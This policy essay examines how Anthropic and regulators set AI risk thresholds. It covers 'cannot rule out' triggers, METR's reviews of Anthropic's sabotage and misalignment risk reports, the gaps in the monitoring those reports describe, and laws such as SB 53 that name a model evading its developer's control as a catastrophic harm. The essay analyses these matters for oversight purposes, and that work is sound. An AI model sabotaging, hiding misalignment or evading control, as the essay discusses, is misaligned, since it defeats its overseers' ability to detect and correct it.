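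The safeguards also had fairly small drawbacks. Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI models that screen conversations and block a narrow range of harmful answers, at first only about biological weapons. These needed some extra computing power and blocked some legitimate requests. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave its systems, which makes a model harder to steal. Acting on a possibility is easiest to defend when the drawbacks are this small, as with Hansson's visitor who puts down a pistol that might be loaded.

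### Why ruling out became harder

A company can sometimes rule out a dangerous ability by testing for an easier one. Under an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic could rule out that a model was able to automate AI research by showing that it couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that fails at those tasks can't replace a research team, but one that passes may or may not be able to, so the test stops being useful once models can pass it.

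The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models score too well for the tests to measure further progress. By early 2026, Anthropic was writing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models to avoid relying solely on threshold assessments.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for arguments instead of the fixed safety levels prescribed in earlier versions. One threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The developer should make "a strong argument" that such a system will not do so. The argument can be simple while the risk is "merely plausible", but it needs more evidence as the risk becomes "harder to rule out". Under this wording,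 the possibility of sabotage is enough to require an argument about what the system is likely to do.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires a positive finding, so uncertainty about whether a model could replace the company's researchers no longer counts as crossing it. The threshold is met if Anthropic determines that its models could replace all its researchers at no more than five times the cost, or that AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible reason. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If a year's work normally made training nine times as effective, a year's work would now have to make it 81 times as effective.

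Anthropic recommends the "strong argument" standard for the whole industry but does not promise to follow it alone. It reasons that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the old policy presented some of Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations as unilateral commitments. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for abandoning its commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

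Anthropic kept a unilateral commitment to maintain its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. A company might treat safeguards and a halt differently because their break-even probabilities differ. Suppose, with invented figures, that either precaution would prevent $10 billion of expected harm if a model has crossed a threshold. Filters that cost $50 million are then worthwhile if the chance that it has crossed is above 0.5 per cent, but a halt that costs $5 billion is worthwhile only if the chance is above 50 per cent. "We cannot rule it out" could justify the filters, but justifying the halt would take evidence that the model has probably crossed the threshold. The calculation depends on the size of the harm, so someone who thinks it could include extinction would accept the halt at a much lower probability.

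### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports describe the level of risk in words. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In August 2026 the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes two probabilistic claims without numbers: that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" and that expected harm from known misalignment is "low".

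In October, METR published a review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

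Someone can believe that a risk is low and still distrust the tests for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that we give a new model a 20 per cent chance of being severely misaligned before assessing it, and that the assessment never raises a false alarm. The table shows the chance that the model is severely misaligned after it passes.

| | The assessment catches 90 per cent of misaligned models | The assessment catches 20 per cent |
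|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is misaligned | 2.4 per cent | 17 per cent |
| Risk of catastrophe if a misaligned model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one | 0.002 per cent | 0.02 per cent |
| Risk of catastrophe if that chance is 1 in 5 | 0.5 per cent | 3.3 per cent |

A weak model poses little risk even if the assessment is poor, but the risk from a more capable model is 0.5 or 3.3 per cent depending on the quality of the assessment. METR's agreement therefore gives little reassurance about later models, because the argument relies partly on limited capability, which AI progress removes.

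The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. The internal version included examples withheld from the public, which led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's February report did not provide enough evidence to show this. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

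In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, the company would have to treat that threshold as crossed, while a rule triggered only by a high risk of catastrophe would not require anything yet.

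### Risk and capability in the law

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whether or not anyone has shown a model to be dangerous. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control.

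"Foreseeable and material" means more than a bare possibility, though the law sets no percentage. But a developer's framework must also explain how the developer identifies capabilities that "could pose" such a risk, so the same duty involves both possibility and probability. Crossing one of these thresholds does not by itself make it illegal to release a model. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" for larger harms, such as existential threats, and the company addresses the legal definition in a separate document.

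The European Union's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. However, it presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties. The developer has the burden of showing that its model is an exception. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, in numbers or in words, and to decide whether the risk is acceptable. They base that decision on tiers defined mainly by what a model can do, with a safety margin for uncertainty.

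In early December 2026, none of the three main proposals in the US Congress had become law. According to Transformer, a publication about AI policy, each would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of any advanced model, so capability alone would determine whether a developer had to seek approval. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

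How much a power to block models restricts companies depends on what the government must show before using it. Anthropic's draft variation on the FRONTIER Act leaked in 2026. Calvin complained, in Mowshowitz's summary, that it seemed to set an "enormously high bar" for blocking a company's systems. Officials could rarely act against an unprecedented danger if they had to prove that a catastrophe was likely, but they could block almost any advanced model if they only had to show that one was possible.

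### Proposals for a number

A regulator could avoid both extremes by setting a maximum probability of harm, as regulators do for reactors and aircraft. The think tank IAPS suggested this for AI in 2024. Its *Responsible Scaling* argues that thresholds should state how much risk AI adds, and gives the example of a 0.01 percentage-point increase in the chance of a biological catastrophe. Tegmark has called for companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence, and regulators could compare that number with such a limit.

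Anthropic already had another kind of numerical threshold. For example, a model reached the threshold for copying itself and adapting if it passed at least half of a set of tasks, where passing a task meant succeeding in at least one attempt in ten. IAPS objected that such a score is hard to translate into a risk to society. A model could reach the threshold and pose little danger because nobody misuses it, or fall short and still be dangerous in a way the tasks did not cover.

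Developers have mostly not adopted limits on the probability of catastrophe, partly because that probability is hard to measure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 trials, a company would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, and it can't run trials of a global catastrophe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that even the risk over the next few months is hard to limit with confidence, because AI might suddenly speed up its own development.

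Forecasts do not solve the problem, because forecasts of AI catastrophe "vary wildly", according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Its expert panel's median forecast is a 0.3 per cent chance of a catastrophe of any kind caused by AI by 2030, which is thirty times the figure in IAPS's example. A company that adopted IAPS's figure as its limit for all AI catastrophes would have to stop, or explain why the experts were wrong. This may be another reason for companies to state their limits in words rather than numbers.

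A limit would also have to specify whether it applies to each year or to each new model, since risk accumulates over repeated releases. Even so, a rough number could help a company set its capability thresholds without calculating the risk from every model it tests.

### When the trigger stays on

A possibility trigger lets a company act before anyone can estimate the risk well. If Anthropic had waited for proof that Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon, that proof might have come from an attack. Acting early also let the company practice using its safeguards before it was sure it needed them, which was one of its stated reasons for doing so. It did need the practice. According to the blog post on the August 2026 report, Anthropic had by then disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed at the time.

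Safeguards adopted because a company cannot rule out a danger are much harder to remove than to adopt. In 2025 Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if it determined that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. Nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, but it had not shown that the risk was low enough to remove them. The 2026 policy commits the company to maintain or improve them. That may be right, because later models are more capable. But evidence that a model is below the threshold usually arrives after the company has released a stronger one, so a rule that requires the company to rule out the danger could keep safeguards in place indefinitely, even if the danger never becomes likely.

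Like Cheney's rule, a "cannot rule out" trigger doesn't set priorities, so a company that can't rule out either of two dangers still has to compare their probabilities and harms to decide which to address first. The trigger could require safeguards for a fixed period, after which the company would need an estimate of the risk, even a wide range, to decide whether to keep them. Outsiders could check that estimate only if companies published much more of their evidence, as Cotra wants them to.
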